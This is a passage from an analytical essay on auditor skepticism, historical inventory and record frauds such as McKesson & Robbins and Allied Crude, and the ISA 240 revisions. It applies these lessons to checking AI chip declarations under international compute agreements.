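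The seniors rated Sam's performance from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations). The average was 3.26 when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam found nothing, very close to the 3.18 and 1.69 in the original 2016 experiment. The gap between ratings for finding a misstatement and finding nothing is large, at nearly one standard deviation of the individual ratings.

Brazel and colleagues describe the lower rating as a penalty, but 1.65 is still above zero, the rating for meeting expectations. Seniors viewed fruitless skepticism favorably, though less favorably than successful skepticism. Neither study included a version in which Sam saw the mismatch and ignored it, so they can't show whether a junior would get a better rating by keeping quiet. That comparison matters most to a junior deciding whether to speak up. A junior who ignores a warning sign stays within the budget,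 and the supervisor may never learn that there was anything to investigate.

The effect has been hard to remove. In 2016 it persisted when Sam had consulted the senior during the investigation, and when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. For the replication, the researchers added a note to the budget file that explained the mismatch, cited the relevant auditing standards and described the extra work. When Sam found nothing, the average rating was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without it. The note made seniors somewhat more inclined to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit rather than lost time, but that result was borderline statistically significant. About a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen an explanation, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

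*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, examined rewards for skepticism that was justified at the time but turned out to be costly. In three experiments, it found that such rewards can reduce auditors' skepticism in later tasks that contain warning signs, according to NC State's press release *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021). The auditors saw skepticism as a risk to themselves and tried to avoid it. They became less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. But when a supervisor consistently rewarded costly skepticism, auditors became less averse to the risk and more skeptical. Rewards may therefore do harm if they are only occasional.

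Researchers later studied which supervisors reward fruitless skepticism. They gave 127 auditors a case in which a junior had correctly spotted a warning sign that proved innocent, then compared their ratings of the junior with 19 facts about the auditors themselves. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* reports that three of these facts were strongly associated with higher ratings: being better at suspending judgment, having been rewarded for their own skepticism, and having worked in places where juniors and seniors consulted each other freely.

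These are correlations, and testing 19 variables at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about one significant result by chance. The study also had no version in which the junior found a misstatement, so some of these supervisors may simply give everyone high marks. The consultation result seems to conflict with the 2016 experiment, where consulting the senior didn't help. But working for years among colleagues who welcome questions may change a supervisor's attitude in a way that consulting on a single case does not.

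An inspectorate for AI chips would face the same problem, since most discrepancies its staff investigated would probably have innocent causes. It could ask supervisors to rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result. None of these experiments tested this, but supervisors would then rate the decision without the information that biased the ratings in the experiments.

### Planning for someone who hides things

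A more skeptical auditor may still run the wrong tests. If a warehouse manager forges repair slips, an auditor who checks 120 slips instead of 60 will still find that they all look genuine. Asking the repair shop for its own records is a much better test. Researchers have therefore looked at ways to help auditors change the kind of testing they do, as well as the amount.

One method is fraud brainstorming, a meeting in which the audit team discusses how managers could falsify the accounts. The American auditing standard SAS No. 99 made these meetings compulsory. In an experiment reported in *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*, auditors first listed ideas alone and then met as a team. The teams ended up with fewer ideas in total but more good ones about fraud, some of which came up only during the meeting. The teams also rated the risk of fraud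 higher than their members had rated it alone, especially when the case did contain fraud. This difference suggests that brainstorming helped auditors tell the cases apart and did not merely make them more suspicious of everyone.

In another method, strategic reasoning, auditors consider how the client might be concealing a fraud. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, tested strategic reasoning and brainstorming on a case with a high risk of fraud. Each method led auditors to make more effective changes to their standard tests. Auditors who used both did not do significantly better than those who used one, so an inspector working alone might get much of the benefit by considering how they would hide the chips themselves.

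Strategic reasoning matters because auditors usually put most of their effort where they think misstatements are most likely. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can exploit this by falsifying the accounts that auditors consider safe. If many do, misstatements in those accounts will be much more common than the usual risk assessment suggests.

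Suppose a company has 200 warehouses and its auditor visits the 20 largest every year. A manager who knows this can safely invent stock at any of the other 180. Now suppose the auditor instead visits the 15 largest and picks five of the remaining 185 at random. If 30 of those 185 contain invented stock, the auditor has about a 59 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 30. The drawback is that the five large warehouses dropped from the fixed list will usually go unvisited. The IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a fact sheet on ISA 240 (Revised), lists stronger provisions on unpredictable testing among the changes to the standard.

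### From the laboratory to a real audit

Experiments have a major advantage over real audits because the researchers wrote the case and know whether it contains fraud. In a real audit, nobody may ever find out. Researchers also have no agreed measure of success, because audit quality has no universally accepted definition, as a board member noted in the PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a speech to accounting academics.

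Experiments that use a short task leave out much of what makes skepticism difficult. An audit can last for months, and auditors must keep working with the managers whose answers they doubt. Fraud is also rare enough that an auditor may see only innocent explanations for years, whereas a participant in a fraud experiment may expect to find it. Managers in a written case also can't notice which tests the auditor prefers and move false inventory elsewhere in response.

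The gap in ratings could be smaller or larger in practice than in the experiment. The seniors who rated Sam knew about only one piece of work. A real supervisor who sees dozens of a junior's investigations could learn that good ones often find nothing, which would shrink the gap. But a real supervisor also has to explain the extra hours to a partner and perhaps to the client, which could widen it. Brazel and colleagues leave open whether managers and partners show the same bias, and whether juniors who receive several low ratings stop looking for inconsistencies.

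Evidence from real audits is more limited. *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* surveyed auditors about their brainstorming meetings on 179 audits and found that the quality varied considerably. It also found some evidence that auditors' assessments of fraud risk followed the warning signs more closely after better meetings. A carefully arranged laboratory session may therefore be a poor guide to the average meeting.

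In a field experiment, *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming*, researchers gave audit partners guidance on how to lead fraud brainstorming meetings. The teams showed more skepticism, talked more about how managers might commit fraud, and identified more fraud risks. These results cover what the teams discussed and planned, and identifying more risks doesn't necessarily lead auditors to discover more fraud. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010) reported on 150 audit clients and 2,614 auditors, but it has been retracted and its results are unusable.

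### What ISA 240 (Revised) changed

The revised international standard on fraud moves auditors away from trusting management but does not adopt presumptive doubt. The IAASB removed the old version's statement that auditors could accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. It also removed references to the auditor's belief, based on past experience, that managers are honest and have integrity.

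The sentence about genuine documents caused the sharpest disagreement. Accounting firms and professional bodies generally wanted to keep it because they feared that without it, people would expect auditors to establish that every document is authentic. Regulators generally supported deleting it and wanted the board to also remove the same idea from ISA 200, the standard that sets out the general aims of an audit. The board deleted the sentence from ISA 240 but left the decision on ISA 200 to a separate project on audit evidence, so the permission remains in that standard for now.

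The practical effect is probably small, because auditors still need to investigate only documents that look suspicious. They do lose a sentence they could cite in their defense after accepting a forged document.

Commenters also defended the references to honesty, arguing that the old text mentioned an auditor's good experience with managers only to tell the auditor to set it aside. The board agreed that this was the intention but thought the words might still distract auditors from the present audit, which it wanted them to approach with a "fresh pair of eyes". Finding nothing wrong at a company for ten years gives an auditor some evidence that its managers are honest, but managers who had deceived the auditor throughout would have left the same clean record.

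The standard also adds or strengthens several duties:

- **Continuous alertness.** Auditors must stay alert throughout the audit for signs of fraud and, after comments on the draft, for fraud risk factors too.
- **Unbiased testing.** When auditors respond to a fraud risk, they must not design their tests to favor evidence that supports management or to exclude evidence that may contradict it.
- **A final stand-back.** Before finishing, auditors must evaluate whether their assessment of the fraud risks is still appropriate and whether they have enough evidence to respond to those risks.

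The fact sheet describes a neutral rule for testing, under which auditors may not favor evidence for or against management. If an auditor suspects that a company invented a sale, asking only the customer's disgruntled former buyer would be as biased as asking only the company's sales director.

The board had left the stand-back out of its draft because other standards already contain similar steps and some people thought there were too many. It changed its mind after respondents commented and another of its project teams concluded that such a step may suit matters that are complex, need separate attention or affect the accounts as a whole. The step gives auditors a set time to look at oddities together. A missing contract, a late delivery and a nervous clerk may each have an innocent explanation, but together they may call for more work.

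Experiments give the new duties modest support. The alertness rule and the stand-back requirement resemble the prompt that improved accuracy in the experiment by Saiewitz and colleagues, though a sentence in a long standard may have less effect than a personal reminder. The research also suggests that how firms rate staff who investigate and find nothing is a stubborn obstacle to skepticism, but none of the skepticism changes on the IAASB's list addresses this.

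Some respondents wanted the IAASB to go further and require a "suspicious mindset", with stronger verbs such as "challenge" and "question". The IAASB refused because it did not want to blur the difference between a financial audit and a forensic audit, which is a specialized search for evidence of fraud. A forensic auditor usually starts with a reason for suspicion, whereas ordinary auditors mostly examine companies that nobody suspects. A larger share of the discrepancies in a forensic audit is therefore likely to be fraudulent, so presumptive doubt causes fewer false alarms there.

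The false-alarm calculation supports the board's refusal as a general rule, but not for every part of an audit. ISA 240 departs from neutrality where the danger is considered greatest, requiring auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue and to treat management override as a risk at every company. A compute agreement could likewise make neutrality the default but presume risk for a few items where false reports are easy to make and harmful to miss, such as chips that a party reports as scrapped.

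## Fraud cases involving false inventories and records

Experiments don't include anyone who spends years trying to deceive the auditor, but reports on real frauds show how people have done so and which evidence failed to expose them. The best reports come from official inquiries and courts. They are written after the fraud is known, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

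### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins was an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. At the end of 1937 it reported assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist, according to findings from 1940 reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). The false assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million that customers supposedly owed, and $75,000 in the bank. They all came from a foreign crude-drug trade that the company had invented.

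The company's president, Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had been convicted of commercial fraud under his own name. Two of his brothers, also using false names, were the assistant treasurer and the head of shipping, receiving and warehousing. A third brother ran the sham firms that pretended to supply the drugs, sell them and handle the money. Companies often divide these jobs among several people so that each can catch the others' mistakes, but that doesn't help if they are all committing the fraud together.

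The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., did a great deal of checking, according to a summary of their testimony in a letter from the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, to its members. They compared the inventory sheets with the stock records, and the prices with invoices and trade journals. They checked what customers owed against copies of invoices and shipping notices. They also saw a contract with the sales agent, a guarantee from the agent's supposed parent company and a credit report on that parent. The papers for the crude drug business agreed with one another because the conspirators had produced them to match.

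Some of the evidence appeared to come from outside McKesson. Five Canadian suppliers supposedly stored the drugs, and the auditors received letters from them, mailed directly to the auditors' offices, confirming how much stock they held. The letters now appear to have been forged, since the suppliers were also sham firms. Although McKesson's staff never handled the letters, they were no more independent as evidence than the company's own invoices.

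The auditors did not write to the customers. They discussed it with the president, who asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary anyway because the records showed large payments soon after the end of the year and the sales agent had guaranteed the accounts against losses of up to $900,000. Even a genuine guarantee of that size would have covered only about a tenth of the false $9 million. The foreign customers were real companies that had done no such business with McKesson, so letters sent to their true addresses would probably have exposed the fraud. The business also had more than 700 unpaid balances but no record of a bad debt or an allowance to a customer. Such a perfect record was a reason to ask questions, but the auditors took it as a sign that the accounts were in excellent condition.

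Checking the movement of cash would not have been enough either. In the early years, McKesson paid out $24.8 million in real money for the imaginary drugs, and all but $2.9 million of it came back as supposed payments from customers.

The auditors spent about 3 percent of the 1937 audit's 21,000 hours, or roughly 630 hours, on the two units where the fraud took place, although those units reported about 30 percent of the assets. When the fraud was discovered in early December 1938, the same firm had audited Coster's businesses for 14 years, and the false assets had grown to about $21 million. The directors testified that they had never doubted the president's integrity.

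### Whether more checking would have helped

Price, Waterhouse argued that an ordinary audit can't be expected to uncover a conspiracy led by a company's president. In its view, such cases were so rare that the extra work to guard against them would cost more than it was worth. Others concluded that only a check of every transaction would have found the fraud.

The SEC rejected both arguments. If the same staff had checked every transaction, they would mostly have seen more forged documents, so the auditors needed evidence that the conspirators had not created.

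The audits had largely followed the accepted practice of the time, but the SEC concluded that the auditors had lacked vigilance and curiosity, and that inspecting inventory and writing to customers would have revealed the overstatement. Both steps were then optional, though many accountants already used them. Even a cursory inspection would have been enough. For years the conspirators had claimed that the drugs were at McKesson's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, but the auditors never went to look or questioned the employees who had supposedly counted them.

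The criticism of the auditors' vigilance is harder to assess. The SEC listed many circumstances that might have led the auditors to discover the fraud, but conceded that they could have explained many of these away for a time. Its stronger point was that the circumstances were so numerous and that some recurred year after year.

### Inventory observation and third-party confirmation

The profession changed its rules before the SEC had finished its report. Under a statement approved in September 1939, which appears in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), two steps became generally accepted practice wherever they were practicable and reasonable and the amounts were significant:

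- **Inventory observation** means that the auditor attends the company's count, watches how the staff do it and may ask them to recount some items.
- **Confirmation of receivables** means that the auditor writes directly to customers to ask whether they owe what the company claims.

An auditor observing an inventory tests the company's count and doesn't have to count everything. If the staff count 400 crates, the auditor might have them recount 20 and open a few. The Institute insisted that auditors are not appraisers or experts in materials. An accountant can see that a crate contains white powder but may not know whether it is the drug on the label.

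The statement also allowed auditors to rely on a letter from an outside warehouse as evidence of the goods it held, but they normally had to make further inquiries if those goods made up a significant share of the company's assets. Without this exception, the letters from McKesson's sham suppliers would have been enough under the new rules. The SEC also wanted auditors to establish the reliability of unknown agents by completely independent means.

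McKesson's president had hired the auditors himself and received their detailed report, and most of the directors didn't know what work had been agreed. The SEC therefore recommended that shareholders elect the auditor, and that directors who were not company officers nominate the candidates and arrange the details of the audit. It decided not to prescribe detailed audit steps, at least until experience showed that the profession's own changes were not enough. A compute agreement would need a similar separation, since a declarant that could veto a letter to its chip supplier would have the same power McKesson's president had.

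### Allied Crude Vegetable Oil

The new rules relied heavily on physical inspection, which failed in the Allied case. Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining Corporation traded soybean and cottonseed oil and kept it in a tank farm at Bayonne, New Jersey. Subsidiaries of American Express took custody of oil in some of the tanks and issued warehouse receipts, documents stating how much a warehouse holds and for whom. Allied used the receipts as security for loans.

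After Allied filed for bankruptcy on November 19, 1963, it emerged that the receipts covered far more oil than the tanks contained. *In Re Ira Haupt & Company* (Motley, 1969), a federal court ruling on claims by a broker that had lent to Allied, distinguishes two kinds of bad receipt. The warehouse company had issued some for oil that wasn't there, and Allied's president, Anthony DeAngelis, had forged others on blank forms taken from the warehouse company's office. The two kinds together apparently came to more than $100 million. Judge Motley was deciding whether to approve a settlement, so she described the evidence a jury might hear and did not rule on whether American Express had been negligent.

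The lenders trusted the receipts because officials of an American Express company had signed them. According to Time's *The Man Who Fooled Everybody*, the bankers and brokers never checked the tanks. The warehouse company took inventories, but they were false. Pipes connected the tanks, so oil could move between them, and an inspector who measured the tanks one at a time could have counted the same oil twice, even if every measurement was correct.

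In about 1960, an anonymous caller had warned American Express that some of the tanks held water instead of oil. The warehouse company found water in a few tanks but attributed it to leaking steam lines. In May 1963, its president wrote that there had never been a shortage at Allied and that the caller had not been heard from in more than three years. The leaks were a plausible explanation, but the lack of recorded shortages was poor evidence because it came from the same inventories that the caller had said were wrong.

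When American Express reviewed its insurance in early 1963, it also considered the wrong risk, that thieves would siphon off real oil. One executive thought it almost inconceivable that, with regular audits, more than $21.5 million of oil could disappear unnoticed. That might have been a reasonable limit for theft, since thieves need time to remove oil, but no such limit applies to oil that exists only in the records.

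The officials who testified said they had not suspected that the inventories were false. An American Express affiliate had lent Allied about $566,000 against one of the receipts that June, which suggests that the officials were telling the truth. But days after the collapse, the warehouse company's secretary wrote that he could not agree that the company had taken every reasonable precaution.

In 1966 a committee of the AICPA studied how auditors should check warehouses. Its conclusions survive in *Public Warehouses* (1972), a standard the PCAOB withdrew in 2016. It doesn't mention Allied, but it addresses many of the same weaknesses. It recommends that the warehouse company's auditor observe counts of the goods, compare them with the records, and write to the holders of receipts. Receipts should be numbered and blank ones locked away, and the auditor might ask the printer which numbers it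 supplied. That would help reveal missing forms, whereas writing to known holders would not reveal a receipt the warehouse had never recorded.

The standard also describes a basic problem with this kind of warehouse, which is that the warehouse company leases space on the premises of the goods' owner or the owner's customer and usually staffs it with people who already worked there. Allied's own employees had access to the open file that held the blank receipts. A data center operator whose staff escorted the inspectors, kept the keys and ran the inventory system would have similar opportunities for fraud.

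### Wirecard and missing bank balances

In 2020, about €1.9 billion in bank balances reported by the German payments company Wirecard could not be found. An auditor can inspect a warehouse, but a bank balance is only a record of what the bank owes, so the auditor has to rely on the bank to confirm it. A statement passed on by the company or its agent is a weak substitute, because either may want to alter it.

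Auditors were already confirming balances with banks in the 1930s, so testing Wirecard's claim did not require a new technique. But confirmation can fail, as it would have at McKesson, where the "bank" that supposedly handled the company's crude drug money was another sham and would have given a false balance if asked. The auditor has to check independently that the bank exists and get its address from a source other than the company's files.

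### The AI server case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted AI chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be their end user. At least $510 million worth of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

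Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to be storing the servers, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas later to try to pass an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The department's announcement doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded.

One defendant is a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that the indictment did not name it or its chief executive. The case is in federal court in Manhattan, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). As of March 20, 2026, two defendants had been arrested and the third was a fugitive. The charges are unproven, and all three are presumed innocent.

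If the allegations are true, they show the limits of counting inventory. An inspector who confirms that a warehouse holds 500 boxes with the right serial numbers has not checked whether the boxes contain working servers. Replicas would be much harder to pass off if the inspector opened a random sample of boxes and switched the machines on.

### Which evidence to trust most

Auditors usually trust what they inspect themselves most, then evidence from independent outside sources, and documents from the audited party least. A company can fabricate its own invoices without help. It needs an outsider's help to falsify independent evidence, and that outsider may have nothing to gain. It has to prepare a physical site to deceive an inspector, who may arrive early or open a box the company did not expect anyone to check.

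The cases strongly support ranking the company's own documents last. They don't show whether inspection or outside sources should rank first, because no case compares inspection with a truly independent source. The false inventories at Allied are a reason not to rely on inspection alone, but outside sources can also fail, in two ways.

A source confirming a record may not be independent, like McKesson's suppliers, or it may be independent but mistaken. A lender who had asked the warehouse company about one of DeAngelis's forged receipts could have learned that it was forged. But if the lender had asked about a receipt the company had actually issued for missing oil, the company would have confirmed it in good faith. An auditor therefore needs to know who controls a source and how the source knows what it claims. For example, a chip maker knows how many chips it shipped to a buyer but may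 have only the buyer's word for where they are now.

Several pieces of evidence are much stronger together if one person could not have faked them all. Suppose a dishonest company has a 30 percent chance of beating each of two checks. If it must deceive two unrelated people, the chance of beating both is 9 percent. If the same accomplice controls both checks, the chance may be close to 30 percent. McKesson's invoices, shipping notices and supplier letters all agreed, but their agreement added little because one group had faked them all.

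In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI companies' safety and security claims. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out deception large enough to matter. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

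### Invented assets and hidden ones

McKesson, Allied and Wirecard all reported assets that were not there, so these cases are mainly about existence. Under a compute limit, the main concern is completeness, meaning whether a declaration leaves anything out. The form of confirmation that auditors adopted in 1939 does little to test completeness, because asking a supplier to confirm a declared purchase will not reveal an undeclared one.

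The same sources can still help if the auditor asks a chip maker for every sale to a party and looks for those missing from the party's list, rather than asking only whether it sold the 100,000 chips on the list. A company that invents assets has to fabricate evidence of events such as deliveries and payments, while one that hides chips has to suppress evidence of real events, some of it in other companies' records. It is unclear which is harder, and these cases can't resolve the question.

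The AI server case involves both problems. The replicas allegedly made the servers appear to be in one country when they were in another. An inspector who counted the replicas would have found the right number and missed that the real servers were gone.

### Why famous failures cannot give a failure rate

A single case can show that a procedure can fail and how, but not how often it fails. Calculating the failure rate requires knowing how many times auditors used the procedure and how many of those times it missed a fraud. Suppose auditors rely on letters from outside warehouses in 100,000 audits, and ten of these later become public scandals. The failure rate would be 1 in 10,000 if those were the only failures, but 1 in 100 if another 990 frauds were never discovered, and no one could tell which was true from the ten scandals alone.

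Famous cases are also unusual. They tend to be large, and they often come to light because the company ran out of money, as Allied did. A smaller fraud at a profitable company could go on for years or end quietly. People study the famous cases because the audit failed, so every procedure the auditors used, including the good ones, appears in the record of a failure.

The lack of famous cases is also weak evidence that fraud is rare. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants claimed that the profession's usual methods had proved sufficient with very few exceptions, and Price, Waterhouse called frauds like McKesson's rare. Neither could have known about frauds that nobody had found. Later estimates based on the collapse of Arthur Andersen suggest that most fraud goes undetected in normal times.

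An inspectorate could measure part of its failure rate by running tests in which it knows the answer. With an operator's consent, a separate team could replace 50 working servers with replicas at a randomly chosen site, or remove some servers from the register, without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors missed the change in 12 of 40 such tests, the inspectorate would know that they miss that particular trick about 30 percent of the time. A real cheat might well use a trick that is harder to detect.

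## What compute verification studies say can be observed

The evidence on how to check a chip declaration comes from design studies and feasibility analyses, not from operating inspections. These studies describe what a method should be able to observe and estimate when it might be ready, but they can't measure how often it misses hidden chips or casts doubt on an honest count.

These studies also share authors. Miles Brundage worked on both *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which proposes six layers of checks, and the report by Harack and colleagues. Aaron Scher, of Scher and Thiergart, also worked on the Harack report. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers.

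The studies concentrate on cheating. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to evade the methods it proposes. Honest errors get less attention, so most of those in the table below are inferred from how each method works.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main honest source of error | What it tests |
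|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number counts on site | Chips at the places inspectors visit | Chips moved or replaced since the reporting date | Existence, and completeness within declared sites |
| Manufacturers' shipment records | Chips sold, and to whom | Returns, resales and late deliveries | Completeness |
| Customs and financial data | Imports and large payments | Re-exports and advance payments | Completeness |
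| Satellite images | Buildings and their cooling equipment | Mistaking another building for an AI data center | Completeness of the list of sites |
| Power draw | Electricity use at a site | Cooling, other equipment and idle chips | Completeness at known sites |
| Chip location signals | A chip's rough location | Network delays, and chips that are broken or offline | Existence and location |
| Workload records | What the chips did, and for how long | Wrong assumptions about efficiency | Completeness of declared use |

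### Counting chips on site

To test existence, an inspector picks serial numbers at random from the declaration, and the operator gives access to those chips. Baker gives a formula for the sample size. If M of the N declared chips do not exist, the sample needed for a probability p of finding at least one false entry is:

*n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)*

Suppose a declaration lists 100,000 chips and an inspector wants a 90 percent chance of catching a false entry. The inspector must check about 22 chips if 10,000 entries are false, 230 if 1,000 are false, and 4,600 if 50 are false. As in a financial audit, the inspector has to decide how many false entries matter before choosing a sample size.

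An honest operator could fail the test because a chip went to another site after the reporting date, and a dishonest operator could falsely claim that this had happened. Baker therefore suggests that sites hold chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that inspectors have a chance to see them.

Inspectors can also test completeness within a declared site, although this would not reveal a second site. They count the chips in the server rooms, check the serial numbers of some of them, and look in rooms that supposedly contain no chips. Building plans help them find hidden rooms, and inspectors at the exits can stop staff from moving chips out.

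Baker suggests checking retirements by having inspectors watch the destruction of old chips, or by requiring a party to store them until they are unusable or obsolete. Storage also helps honest declarants, because an auditor could still find and correct a mistaken entry.

### Records held by other companies and governments

Shipment records are probably the best evidence of completeness for new chips, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A party would struggle to get many new chips without leaving a record at one of these companies.

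Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart write that millions already exist and that they know of no central tracking. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, but they expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for, which is ten times the size of a 100,000-chip declaration. An auditor with access to the makers' own sales records should be able to trace more chips than researchers working from public sources.

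Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites housing just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A shipment record shows only a chip's first destination. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry that operators would update when chips change hands.

Baker and colleagues warn that a chip vendor might collude with the party under inspection, especially if both are in the same country. They are discussing claims about a chip's performance, but the warning applies equally to sales records.

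Customs and financial data are less direct. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports of AI hardware with the needs of its declared data centers, and asking banks to flag unusual purchases. They write that a surge of imports far above those needs "would indicate non-compliance", but this is too strong, because the importer may be sending the chips on to another country, replacing faulty ones, or equipping a site that it will declare next year. A large payment may be a deposit for chips that have not arrived. An auditor should treat such a surge or payment only as a discrepancy.

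These records also have gaps. Customs data leave out chips made in the country that uses them, and a buyer can hide payments behind shell companies.

### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can help find sites that a declaration omits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody tries to hide them. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, as a common unit for comparing chips of different power.

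A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, and its cooling equipment makes it stand out. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need large cooling towers, which only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container.

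The 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Its success with large sites also doesn't show how often it would mistake another building for a data center. Scher and Thiergart add that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. An image may therefore give an auditor a reason to visit a building, but it can't show that the declaration omitted any chips.

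Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, because computers produce heat that is hard to mask. But they say a developer could evade infrared detection by building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

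At a known site, an auditor can compare the electricity bill with the declared chips. The figures above imply about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 100,000 of them would draw roughly 100 MW. If the meter read 105 MW, the extra 5 MW could be going to 5,000 undeclared chips, to ordinary servers, or to cooling in hot weather. A low reading is weak evidence that declared chips are missing, because some may be idle. The meter can't detect spare chips in crates, because they use no electricity.

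Heavy electricity use does not identify an AI site, because cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy power steadily day and night, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures on 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW.

Electricity meters give more accurate figures when they are closer to the chips. Baker and colleagues explain that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, but that the auditor then has to subtract the electricity used by everything except the AI chips, which introduces error. Measuring each chip separately avoids this error but may require altering the servers to fit thousands of small sensors.

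### Location signals and workload records

Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometers from the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so another device could reply in its place if someone extracted that key. H100s already have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart don't know how secure they are. They estimate that location checks of this kind are two to four years away. A secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside an existing chip might take one or two years to develop, plus a year to produce and install.

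Location signals can test whether a declaration is complete only if the auditor has a full list of the chips that exist. Otherwise nobody can tell which signals are missing. Even with a full list, a chip that sends no signal may be broken, switched off or hidden.

Workload records are useful when an agreement limits what parties do with their chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on ownership doesn't require them, because the checker needs only the parties' declarations and a search for undeclared clusters. To enforce a limit on training, the checker has to know whether the declared work explains how the chips spent their time. One method, which they call compute accounting, uses this calculation:

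*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)*

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful work on the model. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, at 40 percent efficiency. If the checker assumes 50 percent, the declared work accounts for only 5.76 million chip-hours. Even though the operator has hidden nothing, the other 1.44 million look like 2,000 chips running undeclared work all month.

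The opposite mistake helps an operator who cheats. If the checker assumes 40 percent and the operator achieves 50 percent, the operator can finish the declared work with 1.44 million chip-hours to spare and use them secretly without leaving a gap in the accounts.

Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency because it protects against cheating, but they recognize that it causes false alarms. To reduce these alarms, they suggest using the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it. About 50 percent is already common in AI training, but across all kinds of work, chip use ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of the peak, so no single assumption would suit every data center.

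The checker must also confirm that the declared work took place. One proposal is to repeat part of that work in a small data center that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues say such data centers still need to be built.

### How ready the methods are

The methods that need the least new technology depend on people. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and construction workers or suppliers might also know about an undeclared site. These layers could begin with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can choose loyal staff and limit what each of them knows. The other three use features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure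 things such as power. Parties could probably get around these three until researchers solve several open problems.

Scher and Thiergart similarly find that most of the approaches they review need years of research, but they think chip counts and an ownership registry could both be ready within a year if governments granted access. Wasil and colleagues regard satellites, customs data and other methods that need no cooperation as a starting point. They think no single method is foolproof, but several together could cover each other's weaknesses.

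Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computation as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic, since they think many agreements can likely be verified even if governments need verification very soon. Much of the difference arises because Scher and Thiergart allow physical access to make up for missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that governments will insist on protecting even their most secret uses of AI. The lower rating from Harack and colleagues doesn't mean that chip declarations are impossible to check, because counting chips reveals much less than inspecting computations.

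Baker gives the most favorable assessment of chip accounts. Baker's hypothetical system has at least five layers of defense against chips at undeclared locations and three against tampering. Baker tentatively considers it highly reliable, mainly by analogy with nuclear inspections, where similar methods have worked well.

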